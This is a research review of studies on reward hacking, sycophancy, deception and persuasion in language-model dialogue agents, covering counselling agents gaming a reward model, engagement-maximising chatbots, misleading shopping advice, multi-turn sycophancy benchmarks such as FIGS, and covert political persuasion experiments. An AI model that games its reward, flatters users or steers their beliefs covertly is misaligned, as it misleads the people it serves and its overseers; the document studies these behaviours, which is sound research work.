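The 2024 experiments used feedback that the researchers had designed to be exploitable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary reward model, fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists, to train a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 as a counselling agent in both single-turn and multi-turn form.

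An outside benchmark, MindEval, tested whether a higher reward meant better counselling. The agent holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients, and a judge model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical competence and the relationship with the patient. If the reward keeps rising while this score falls, the agent is probably gaming the reward.

In the single-turn run, the agent wrote one reply to a recorded conversation and received a score for that reply. The MindEval score rose to 3.69, then fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also became longer and more formulaic. When one client answered a question about irritation with "Kinda took over", the agent responded with several paragraphs, an analysis of the client's triggers and a choice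 of three exercises.

For the multi-turn run, a language model played the patient and the agent wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply in light of the conversation so far, and the whole conversation earned the average:

$$R=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{t=1}^{4} r(h_t,y_t).$$

Every reply got credit or blame based on how this average compared with the averages of other conversations from the same starting point. The reward model could now see the agent's earlier replies, so it could penalize repetition. The result was still similar, with MindEval scores improving at first and then declining as the reward rose.

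Some of the habits were the same too, including asking several questions at once and offering the client a choice between two interpretations. The formula helps explain this because it averages the scores of four replies. A trick that adds one point to a reply's score adds a quarter of a point to the average, or a full point if the agent uses it in all four replies. The average therefore preserves the reward model's mistakes about single replies.

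This run tests only one form of trajectory training. The reward is the earlier trajectory objective with $\gamma=1$, divided by four, so the agent is rewarded for an opening that improves the scores of later replies. But the scores estimate what a psychologist would prefer, not how the patient feels or whether the patient returns. Changing the patient increases the agent's reward only if the patient's next messages help it write replies that the reward model scores highly. Training on a rating of the whole session, or on a measure of the patient's progress a month later, could produce different behavior.

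The lists of habits found during training are weak evidence about influence. Baldo and colleagues had a second language model look for undesirable behaviour during training and write a penalty for each kind it found, a method they call Dynalize. Two of the 13 habits it found in the multi-turn run were forms of inflated praise, such as calling an ordinary remark "powerful". None of the 20 habits from the single-turn run was inflated praise, although one was similar (telling clients that they have had an important insight before they agree). But when Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model to avoid those 20 habits and ran single-turn training again, praise for the client's own insight appeared there too. The lists also don't compare how common each habit was in the two kinds of training, so they can't show that a longer horizon led to more flattery.

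Adding about 15,000 new comparisons to the original 30,000 and retraining the reward model didn't stop the gaming. The agent found a mostly different set of tricks. Dynalize worked better because it kept adding penalties as new habits appeared. Under Dynalize, the single-turn agent finished at 3.80 on MindEval, and the multi-turn agent's scores also stayed high.

### Rewarding the agent when the user stays

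Unlike Baldo and colleagues, whose patients did not influence the reward, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a chatbot for keeping the user in the conversation in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*. They warn that an agent trained this way may prolong the dialogue with repetitive questions or other tactics without improving what it says. This is a known kind of reward gaming, but they do not report how often it happened. Their experiments compare a short horizon with a longer one and measure an outcome that users decide.

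The simulated user was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on conversations between real players and characters in an online game. Before each of its messages, it either continued or ended the conversation. If $P$ is the probability that it ends the conversation after the agent's reply, the reward for that reply is

$$r = 1-\min(2\alpha P,\,1).$$

Here $\alpha$ starts at 1 and rises slowly, so the user becomes harder to please during training. At first, a reply that leaves a 10% chance of the conversation ending earns 0.8, and one that leaves a chance of 50% or more earns nothing.

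The short-horizon agent sampled several replies at each turn and learned from their immediate rewards. For the long-horizon agent, the researchers also simulated how the conversation might continue after each reply. Each reply's reward was 30% its immediate reward and 70% the average reward at the ends of these continuations. The simulations ran up to five exchanges past the first reply, and fewer past later replies.

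With a 14-billion-parameter agent, conversations averaged 4.11 exchanges after short-horizon training and 5.23 after long-horizon training. Some of that difference may come from improvements to the simulated user. The researchers also added the parts of their method one at a time, which gives a better estimate of the effect of looking ahead. When the agent already trained with the improved user, adding the two steps that let it look ahead increased the average from 4.47 to 5.23 exchanges. With two 8-billion-parameter models, the same steps increased it from 3.98 to 4.32 and from 3.94 to 4.22.

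This is fairly good evidence that a longer horizon helped agents keep simulated users in the conversation. But looking ahead also meant generating roughly twelve times as many exchanges in training, and that extra practice could account for some of the gain.

Five hired evaluators then talked with the agents without knowing which was which. Their conversations lasted an average of 4.60 exchanges with the short-horizon agent and 4.95 with the long-horizon one. They rated the two almost equally engaging, at 2.72 and 2.77 out of 4, and gave 2.79 to a version with no reinforcement learning. The long-horizon agent scored a little higher for consistency and variety. There were only five evaluators and the differences were small, so these results can't show whether people kept talking because the conversation was better or because the agent had become better at keeping them talking.

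A longer conversation counts as influence in the broad sense, since the agent's behaviour changed what the user chose to do, but calling it manipulation requires evidence about how the agent did it. One published example favours the long-horizon agent. When a user wishes the world would blow up, the long-horizon agent responds with sympathy and asks what has happened. The short-horizon agent jokes about watching the fireworks and later pretends to know the user's office address, and the user leaves after asking for it. Both agents' instructions also banned meaningless phrases intended to keep the user talking, which may have prevented the most obvious tricks.

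### Training that made agents more honest

If rewards can teach an agent to mislead, different rewards should be able to teach it not to. Two studies support this. One changes what the rater knows, and the other rewards the agent for leaving the user with accurate beliefs.

Liang and colleagues, whose shopping assistants learned to misdescribe televisions, also tested their agents on people. Two hundred participants tried to buy a product that met a given requirement, with advice from one of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. One version was trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price before deciding, and the agents' answers came from a prepared set. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement and could return it.

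| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with both agents immediately after the conversation, although one had led them to make much worse purchases. This is good evidence that training can change how an agent influences real people's choices. It also shows that a satisfaction rating at the end of a conversation can miss the effect.

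The hindsight in this study is a kind of horizon, but a different one from the reward horizon. It extends over what happens to the user after the conversation, while the reward horizon extends over the agent's later replies. Liang and colleagues prove that $N$ steps of hindsight measure the difference between two agents' value to the user with an error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

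With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 with 50 steps of hindsight. The agent could still be writing a single reply. The experiment changed what the rater knew and kept the task and starting model fixed, so it did not test the effect of rewarding early replies for later ones.

Their simulations also suggest that hindsight doesn't have to be very accurate. With one training method, the average benefit was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 when a 70-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, and 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter assistant simulated them itself. As in the 2024 experiments, a standard sycophancy test detected very little of the harm. The score of an assistant trained on immediate ratings rose only from 0.685 to 0.700.

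Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used trajectory training itself to reduce deception. In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Both are language models, and only the seller knows the truth about the house's features. The researchers measure how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs are at the end than at the beginning:

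$$\text{belief misalignment}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert \phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true features, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ replies, and the bars denote the sum of the errors over all features. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer starts out 50% sure that it has one. If two replies from the seller raise this to 90%, the garage adds 0.2 to the score. A seller can do this through hints and omissions, without stating a falsehood. This measure correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, based on 60 conversations, and matched them better than four alternatives, including counts of false statements.

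The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter seller over whole conversations with low belief misalignment as the reward. These are some of the results, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate less deceptive conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
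| Trained only for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained over conversations for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the drop from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction in deception. The drop is large, but the exact percentage depends on the rescaling, because the original measure can be negative when a seller leaves the buyer better informed. Task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, which the researchers don't consider significant. Training rewarded the same measure used in the test, so part of the improvement may be specific to this simulated buyer.

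This agent also learned to steer the listener because doing so earned more reward, but it steered the listener toward a more accurate belief. A long horizon can therefore support honest influence as well as manipulation, depending on what earns reward. The experiment doesn't show that the long horizon was necessary, because no seller in the comparison was trained on single replies with the same penalty. The seller that only imitated less deceptive conversations also achieved well over half the reduction in deception, with almost no loss of task reward.

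The seller trained only for task reward was about as misaligned as the starting model, but its task reward was lower than before training. Because training failed to improve the reward, as in the 10-step runs in 2024, the absence of extra deception is only weak evidence that training an agent to make a sale over a whole conversation doesn't make it more deceptive.

### What each study held fixed

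The five studies changed different parts of training, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | The share of exploitable users, and the safeguards | Starting model and training method in the main experiments | Harmful replies and simulated users' actions |
| Baldo and colleagues | The horizon, the history's author and the user, all together | Starting model, reward model and benchmark | Quality of counselling |
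| Peng and colleagues | The horizon and the amount of sampling | Starting model and type of reward | How long users kept talking |
| Liang and colleagues | What the rater knew | Task and starting model | Real people's purchases and regret |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | The reward and the training method | Task and type of listener | Accuracy of a simulated buyer's beliefs |

Peng and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison of training horizons (single replies or whole conversations) with an outcome that reflects influence. But that outcome, staying in the conversation, is a poor measure of manipulation. Liang and colleagues measured harm to real people's choices but didn't vary the horizon, and no study in this group did both.

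The action-advice environment would suit the matched comparison described earlier. If the agent with the longer horizon persuaded many more users to take the harmful action, the longer horizon would be the cause. The 10-step version would need a more stable training method than the one available in 2024, and the experimenter would have to confirm that the reward had risen before interpreting a null result.

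## Benchmarks of sycophancy over many turns

The sycophancy tests that missed most of the manipulation in those training experiments evaluate one reply at a time. Newer benchmarks put an agent under pressure for several turns and record whether it gives in. Current models often do, though usually not in their first reply. Either training on single replies or training on whole conversations could cause this.

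### Scripted pressure

A multi-turn benchmark needs a user who applies pressure, a judge that decides whether the agent has given in, and a score. The user can follow a script, or a language model can play the user and react to what the agent writes. The judge is usually another language model. The score is either the share of conversations in which the agent gives in or the turn at which it first does so.

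*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which has 500 scripted conversations with five user messages each. In 100 of them, the agent must defend an assigned position in a debate, and the user answers every reply with the same sentence of disagreement. In the other 400, the user's first question contains a stereotype or a false assumption, which the user defends in later messages, for example with personal experience or supposed evidence. GPT-4o judges each reply. One score, Turn of Flip, measures how long the agent holds the expected position, and another counts how often it changes sides.

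In the debates, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model held its position for an average of 4.90 turns out of 5. The 7-billion-parameter version held it for 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times. Each change reverses the one before, so the smaller model must sometimes have returned to its assigned side while the user was still objecting, which looks like inconsistency as well as sycophancy. Ignorance explains only part of the models' failure to challenge false assumptions. When Hong and colleagues asked models directly about assumptions they had not challenged, the models called them false 51–75% of the time.

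*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions instead, so the judge only had to check the answer. After the agent answered, the user challenged it one, three or seven times. Some challenges came from templates, such as "Are you sure?", and others were arguments that a second model had written for a wrong answer. With one set of templates, Llama 3.1 (8B) had an accuracy of 29% after one challenge, 6% after three and 5% after seven. Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% to 30% between the first and seventh challenges.

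Accuracy can fall like this even if an agent doesn't become more compliant as the conversation goes on. An agent with the same 20% chance of giving in at every challenge has a 67% chance of having given in by the fifth. Llama's accuracy had almost stopped falling by the third challenge, which looks more like an early collapse than a gradual decline.

The wording of the challenge also matters, but benchmarks usually hold it fixed. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each benchmark uses its own number of turns and style of pushback, without testing how much these choices affect the score.

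### How FIGS separates empathy from sycophancy

The user in SYCON Bench never offers a valid reason to change position, so you can't tell from the scores whether a model gives in to pressure or is persuaded by good evidence. Some benchmarks also count sympathy as a sign of sycophancy, so a model can be scored as sycophantic for being kind. FIGS, which Pulipaka and colleagues released in September 2026, addresses both problems.

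FIGS has 500 scenarios, of which 390 test sycophancy. The other 110 test whether the agent acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves decisions to the user (the researchers call this calibrated validation). Each conversation has five user messages and five replies. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the user. It follows a plan that sets what the user wants from each message and which arguments or pressure to use, but it writes each message in response to the agent.

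A second language model reads the whole conversation and scores sycophancy and validation separately from 1 to 4, where only a 1 is a pass. For sycophancy, it finds the sentence that most favours the user's preferred version of events and judges what removing it would change. In the earlier example of the team lead's complaint about a late colleague, a stray compliment would score 2, because the advice would be the same without it. A sentence calling the delay deliberate would score 3 if removing it changed the letter's message, or 4 if the accusation was the point of the letter. For validation, the model ignores the sympathetic words and checks whether the reply still addresses the person who wrote.

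Pulipaka and colleagues tested this separation with 50 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion that the evidence supported and the other just endorsed the user. The validation score from ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark of social sycophancy, flagged 100% of the correct replies and 96% of the endorsing ones. The FIGS judge flagged none of the correct replies and 96% of the endorsing ones. Another ELEPHANT score, for accepting the user's framing, did better than the validation score, flagging 10% of the correct replies and 88% of the endorsing ones. But when the researchers varied the style of the correct replies, it flagged at least 70% of them in every style.

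They also applied SYCON's scoring to 55 scenarios in which the user brings good new evidence. It recorded a change of side in 25 conversations, but the FIGS judge found no sycophancy in 14 of them. In nine other conversations, the agent never changed sides but the FIGS judge found sycophancy. The comparison is a little unfair to SYCON, which is designed for scenarios with an assigned position, and these have none.

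The FIGS judge agreed with human labels about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. But the choice of judge can greatly change the results. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval, a benchmark of factual questions followed by rebuttals, GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 conversations as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 using the same instructions and answers.

On FIGS itself, eight current models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios with an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before the conversation). The researchers also tried a prompt that demanded accuracy and, for four of the models, one that asked for both accuracy and warmth. These are the failure rates for those four, with sycophancy first and validation second:

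| Model | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% / 5.5% | 7.4% / 41.8% | 24.9% / 0.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% / 5.5% | 16.2% / 8.2% | 28.2% / 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% / 5.5% | 7.4% / 10.0% | 18.7% / 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 15.5% | 8.2% / 0.0% |

A benchmark that measured only sycophancy would rank the accuracy prompt best and not detect its downside, which was large for Gemini. The balanced prompt avoided that downside, although the researchers had tuned it using their own scoring rules.

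These rates don't estimate how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of every scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. The benchmark also provides little information about stubbornness. No model under the ordinary or accuracy prompt ever failed for refusing to accept good evidence, so the scenarios that present such evidence mainly check that the judge doesn't penalize justified changes of mind.

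### When agents give in

For each failed conversation, the FIGS judge quotes the sentence that shows the failure most clearly. With the ordinary prompt, 6% of the quoted sycophancy failures came from the agent's first reply, and 17%, 20%, 26% and 31% came from its second, third, fourth and fifth replies. Among the most severe failures, 99% came after the first reply.

A test that stopped after one reply would therefore miss most of what FIGS detects. But part of this pattern comes from the benchmark's design. An agent can't give in to pressure before the user has applied any, and only 2% of failures of that kind appeared in the first reply. The figure was 17% for failures in which the agent's initial judgement was already biased towards the user, which require no pushback. The judge also quotes the clearest failure, which may come a reply or two after the agent started to yield.

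The late failures could mean that agents become more compliant in long conversations, or just that the simulated user applies the strongest pressure last. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by putting the same arguments and pleas into a single opening message. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) offers some evidence that the structure of the conversation matters. On medical questions, 7.0% of responses in multi-turn interactions were sycophantic, compared with 2.5% in single-turn ones. The difference appeared for every kind of evidence the user offered and every role the user claimed. It also appeared in four of the five models, while the fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both settings.

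*SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to as many as 25 turns, with each challenge responding to the agent's last reply. Pulipaka and colleagues object that few real users would challenge an agent almost continuously for that long. FIGS is closer to ordinary conversation, but five replies are too few to show what happens over an afternoon.

### Where sycophancy enters in training

Researchers often blame sycophancy on RLHF, because raters tend to like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or both together are responsible. Most companies don't release the intermediate versions of their models that would help settle this. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for OLMo 3, along with its training data, and two groups that used them reached apparently opposite conclusions.

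OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model is trained first on ordinary text, then on example answers, then on pairs of replies, and finally on tasks with checkable results. The third stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked a model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer once. They repeated this with 11 differently worded challenges. Before DPO, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. After DPO, it switched 32% of the time. The last stage of training made little difference.

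For almost half of the pairs, the developers took the chosen reply from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, assuming the large model's reply would be better. The large model also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a new model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time, even though no human raters had chosen flattering replies. When they swapped the chosen and rejected replies, the new model gave in 0.6% of the time.

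The replies looked harmless. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 contained a factual correction by the user. The agent did not abandon a correct answer in any of those 11. The model apparently learned its tendency to give in from many small differences between the two writers. Training it only to imitate the chosen replies produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the rejected replies mattered.

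Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the usual explanation. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the model already had at least 92% of its later score before preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. The table shows both groups' results for OLMo 3.

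| Test | After ordinary text | After example answers | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer after one challenge (Blank and colleagues) | – | 12% | 32% | About the same |
| Abandons a correct answer under escalating rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
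| Social sycophancy (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest. All three of Yang and colleagues' scores for OLMo 3 also rose during DPO, by 2 to 4 points. Their tests were harder to pass, so the scores were already high and had less room to rise. The effect of DPO also depends on which models wrote the replies. Tülu 3's developers used replies from a mixture of models, and Blank and colleagues found that its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When they retrained it on pairs from the same large and small models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

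Yang and colleagues make a good case that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, or usually the largest. In their OLMo 3 results, the biggest late increase, 11.7 points in agreement with opinions, came from the final stage, which rewards verifiable answers rather than approval. But they can't fully rule out an indirect effect of preference training, because many of the example answers in the earlier stage came from commercial models that had themselves gone through it.

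*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the preferred replies in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on such data can reward unwarranted agreement in particular situations without making a model flatter users in general.

The form of the data matters more to the question of reward horizon than the two groups' disagreement. OLMo 3's preference pairs compare single replies, so this is reply training even when a pair includes a longer history. The 20-point rise therefore needed no reward for later turns, and such a tendency can add up. If a model had an independent 12% chance of giving in at each challenge, it would have a 47% chance of giving in at least once over five challenges. At 32%, that chance would be 85%. Real challenges aren't independent,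 since a model that has held firm once may be more likely to do so again, but an agent can drift a long way without conversation-level training.

### Real users and simulated ones

All of these benchmarks use scripted or simulated users. To check whether the choice of simulator affected their results, Pulipaka and colleagues tested three agents with three simulators of increasing strength: the usual DeepSeek model, Gemma 4 (26B) and GPT-6 Astra. Sycophancy hardly changed. Across the simulators, the DeepSeek agent failed 38–42% of the scenarios, Gemini 67–72% and GLM 57–64%, and these differences are within the margin of error for 100 scenarios. Validation failures rose steeply with the stronger simulators, from 17% to 42% for the DeepSeek agent, because those simulators restated the user's feelings more persistently and cold replies stood out more.

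In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked with four versions of a model without knowing which was which. The researchers had fine-tuned two of the versions on the earlier ratings, using forms of DPO. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's profile.

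Another language model rated the fine-tuned models half a point higher for sycophancy than the others, on a scale from 1 to 10. People also gave higher ratings to conversations with more sycophantic replies, even after the researchers accounted for length and other traits. The training data consisted of preferences between single replies, so this is further evidence, this time from live conversations with people, that training on single replies can increase sycophancy.

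Kirk and colleagues then used each party's sycophancy on one turn to predict the other's on the next, in conversations with at least three user messages, taking into account how sycophantic the other party had already been. When a person was one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was 0.15 points more sycophantic on average. When the model was one point more sycophantic, the person's next message was 0.06 points more sycophantic. With simulated users, the model's effect on the user was the same, but when the user was one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was 0.08 points less sycophantic.

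People and models reinforced each other's sycophancy, but models became less sycophantic when simulated users became more so. The simulated users were much more sycophantic to begin with, averaging 3.4 out of 10, compared with 1.2 for the people. Perhaps models become warmer in response to a little warmth from a person, but not in response to effusive praise from a simulator.

The human feedback loop is weak. The product of the two effects is about 0.01 (0.15 × 0.06), so only about 1% of a rise in the user's sycophancy would return to the user through the model's next reply. Each side's own habits could prolong the effect, but these numbers are not evidence of a rapid spiral. They are also correlations, and a conversation that turns to good news could make both sides more agreeable without either influencing the other.

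The results of PRISM-X and the simulator test in FIGS are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. FIGS showed that replacing one simulator with another barely changes how often an agent gives in when the plan stays the same. All three simulators were language models, so they could share unrealistic habits. PRISM-X showed that one simulator, an older model with a simple persona prompt, responded differently from the people it was imitating. A newer simulator with a detailed plan might do better, but nobody has tested this by having people play the users in FIGS.

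Until then, FIGS is better evidence of which models resist a given kind of pressure than of how quickly a conversation with a real person would drift. The reversed effect also adds to the doubts about training agents with simulated users.

### The missing matched comparison

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from a multi-turn sycophancy benchmark on matched agents, one trained on single replies and the other on whole conversations. The eight models in FIGS differ in almost everything, and their reward horizons aren't public. Blank and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared stages of training, but none of those stages rewarded an agent's replies for the user's later behaviour. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling agent both ways and found similar reward gaming, but they measured counselling quality.

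*TurnWise* (2026) comes close in a different way, by adding multi-turn conversations to OLMo 3's training data while keeping the same training settings. This made the training examples longer but did not extend the reward horizon. The paper also studies how capable models are in long conversations rather than how easily they give in.

Once the two agents existed, the test would take little additional work. An experimenter could run both through the 390 sycophancy scenarios in FIGS, which are the same for every agent. Individual results are noisy. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same agent twice on a scenario, the verdict changed 29% of the time. A difference of less than about 5 points between the two agents could therefore easily be due to chance, and detecting one that small would take repeated runs.

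## Persuasion and advice experiments with human participants

Experiments with people can measure how far an agent could move a real person, which tests with simulated users can't. None of the experiments below compares an agent trained on single replies with one trained on whole conversations, but they do show that choosing replies for their effect on people makes an agent more influential. The amount of influence also depends heavily on the situation. Chatbots that promoted certain books more than doubled the share of people who chose them, while eight weeks of covert political argument moved opinion by about one percentage point.

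### Selecting replies for their effect on opinions

The strongest evidence on selecting replies comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom talked with a language model about a political issue. They instructed the model to persuade the participant of an assigned position without revealing that aim. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. Most of the control group chatted about a harmless topic, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

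The second experiment tested two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was to train models to imitate about 9,000 earlier conversations after which people's opinions had ended up closer to the model's position than their starting opinions and backgrounds would predict.

The other was reply selection:

1. A reward model, built from GPT-4o, learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would turn out to be.
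2. After each message from the participant, the agent wrote 12 candidate replies.
3. The reward model scored all 12, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The researchers randomly assigned nearly 20,000 people to a small or a large version of Llama 3.1 that used reply selection, imitation, both or neither. Without either method, the models moved opinions by 7.3 points. Reply selection added 2.32 points. It raised the effect of the small version, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

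Reply selection added less to the persuasiveness of commercial models, which already moved opinions by 9.8 points. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where the reward model chose from 20 candidates, for a combined estimate of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the 12 or 20 candidate replies from these models are rather similar, which limits what selection can add. They also think their method understates the potential effect of selection, because all the candidates came from the same instructions. Selection might add more if the reward model could also choose between different approaches, such as a story and a list of statistics.

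Imitation's failure is surprising because the examples came from conversations that had apparently worked. The reason may be that a person's change of opinion is a noisy measure of the quality of an agent's replies. Someone may move 20 points because of one good argument among seven replies, or because they gave a careless first rating. Imitation copies all seven replies in both cases, whereas the reward model can compare thousands of conversations and learn which kinds of reply tend to come before a large change.

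With selection, the share of the agents' claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89. Selection also added about one factual claim per conversation, and across the experiments the most persuasive agents were usually those that made the most claims. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the agents more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise. More likely, selection favoured replies with many facts and figures, and an agent that produces more of them gets more of them wrong.

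The gain of 2.32 points is about the same as the effect of a prompt: instructing a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was larger, with the March 2025 version moving opinions 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version. So a developer's ordinary training can change a model's persuasiveness more than this deliberate attempt did. The two versions differ in the later training that OpenAI gave them, but the reward horizon of that training isn't public, so the cause could be the reward horizon or something unrelated.

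Models have since become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts did, according to Tadepalli's (2026) summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* These results make the question about training more important, but they don't help answer it, because the researchers told the models to persuade and did not vary the models' training.

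### What the score for a reply predicts

According to their supplementary methods, Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model to predict persuasive impact at the end of the full conversation. They cut every conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained the model to make this prediction from each part. Participants rated their opinions only before and after the conversation, so there was no record of how much each turn had changed them. The main text describes the model as predicting belief change at each turn, which could be misread as a reward horizon of a single reply.

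The agent therefore chose its reply by

$$y_t=\arg\max_{y\in\{y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(12)}\}}\hat I(h_t,y),\qquad \hat I(h_t,y)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\text{impact at the end}\mid h_t,y\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far and $\hat I$ is the reward model's forecast. The agent makes a new choice at every turn, but the forecast covers everything that usually follows such a reply.

Suppose a participant rates a policy at 40. The agent could cite a striking statistic that would move her to 44 at once but irritate her, so that she finishes at 45. Or it could ask a question that would leave her at 40 but bring out her main objection, which the agent could then answer, so that she finishes at 50. The statistic would score higher on immediate change, but the question would score higher on a perfect forecast of the final impact.

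The experiment doesn't show whether that difference matters in practice. It compared selecting replies for their predicted final effect with not selecting them at all, so the gain of 2.32 points could come entirely from replies that persuade people immediately. The failure of imitation doesn't show it either, because that method also used the result of the whole conversation to choose its examples. The selection method also isn't trajectory training in the usual sense, because the agent that writes the candidate replies never learns from the choices, and the forecast reflects how earlier agents continued their conversations without this kind of selection.

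Researchers could easily adapt this set-up to test the effect of horizon, though. They could ask one group of participants for their opinion after every turn and use the answers to train two reward models, one to predict the opinion after the next user message and the other to predict it at the end of the conversation. They would then use each model to select from the same agent's candidate replies in conversations with new participants. The total benefit of selection was only 2.32 points, so the difference between the two versions might be small and hard to detect.

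### Rewards for every turn and for the final decision

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, measured belief at every turn, but their listeners were all language models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a larger model, which played people facing decisions about health, money, work, education or relationships. Each simulated listener had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure.

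After each exchange, the researchers asked the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener felt more open to the proposal than before. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", then deleted the questions so that the conversation continued without them. The listener's belief $B_t$ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions, and runs from −1 to 1. The reward for a turn is half the change in that belief.

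Agents could also earn a reward at the end. It was +3 if the listener accepted, +1 for a conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for a refusal. Some agents earned up to 2 points more or less according to a judge model's view of their strategy. Liu and colleagues then tested each agent on 120 new scenarios:

| What earned reward | Listeners who fully accepted |
|---|---|
| Change in belief on each turn | 19.2% |
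| Final decision | 24.2% |
| Final decision and judge's score | 35.8% |
| All three | 52.5% |

The agent rewarded only for belief changes won many conditional acceptances (37.5%) but seldom got the listener to commit. Doubling the weight on belief changes caused a similar problem in the combined agent, which moved the listener's belief just as far but secured full acceptance only 30.0% of the time. An agent can evidently make a listener more receptive without changing the decision, so an experiment that measured only receptiveness or only decisions could miss an effect on the other.

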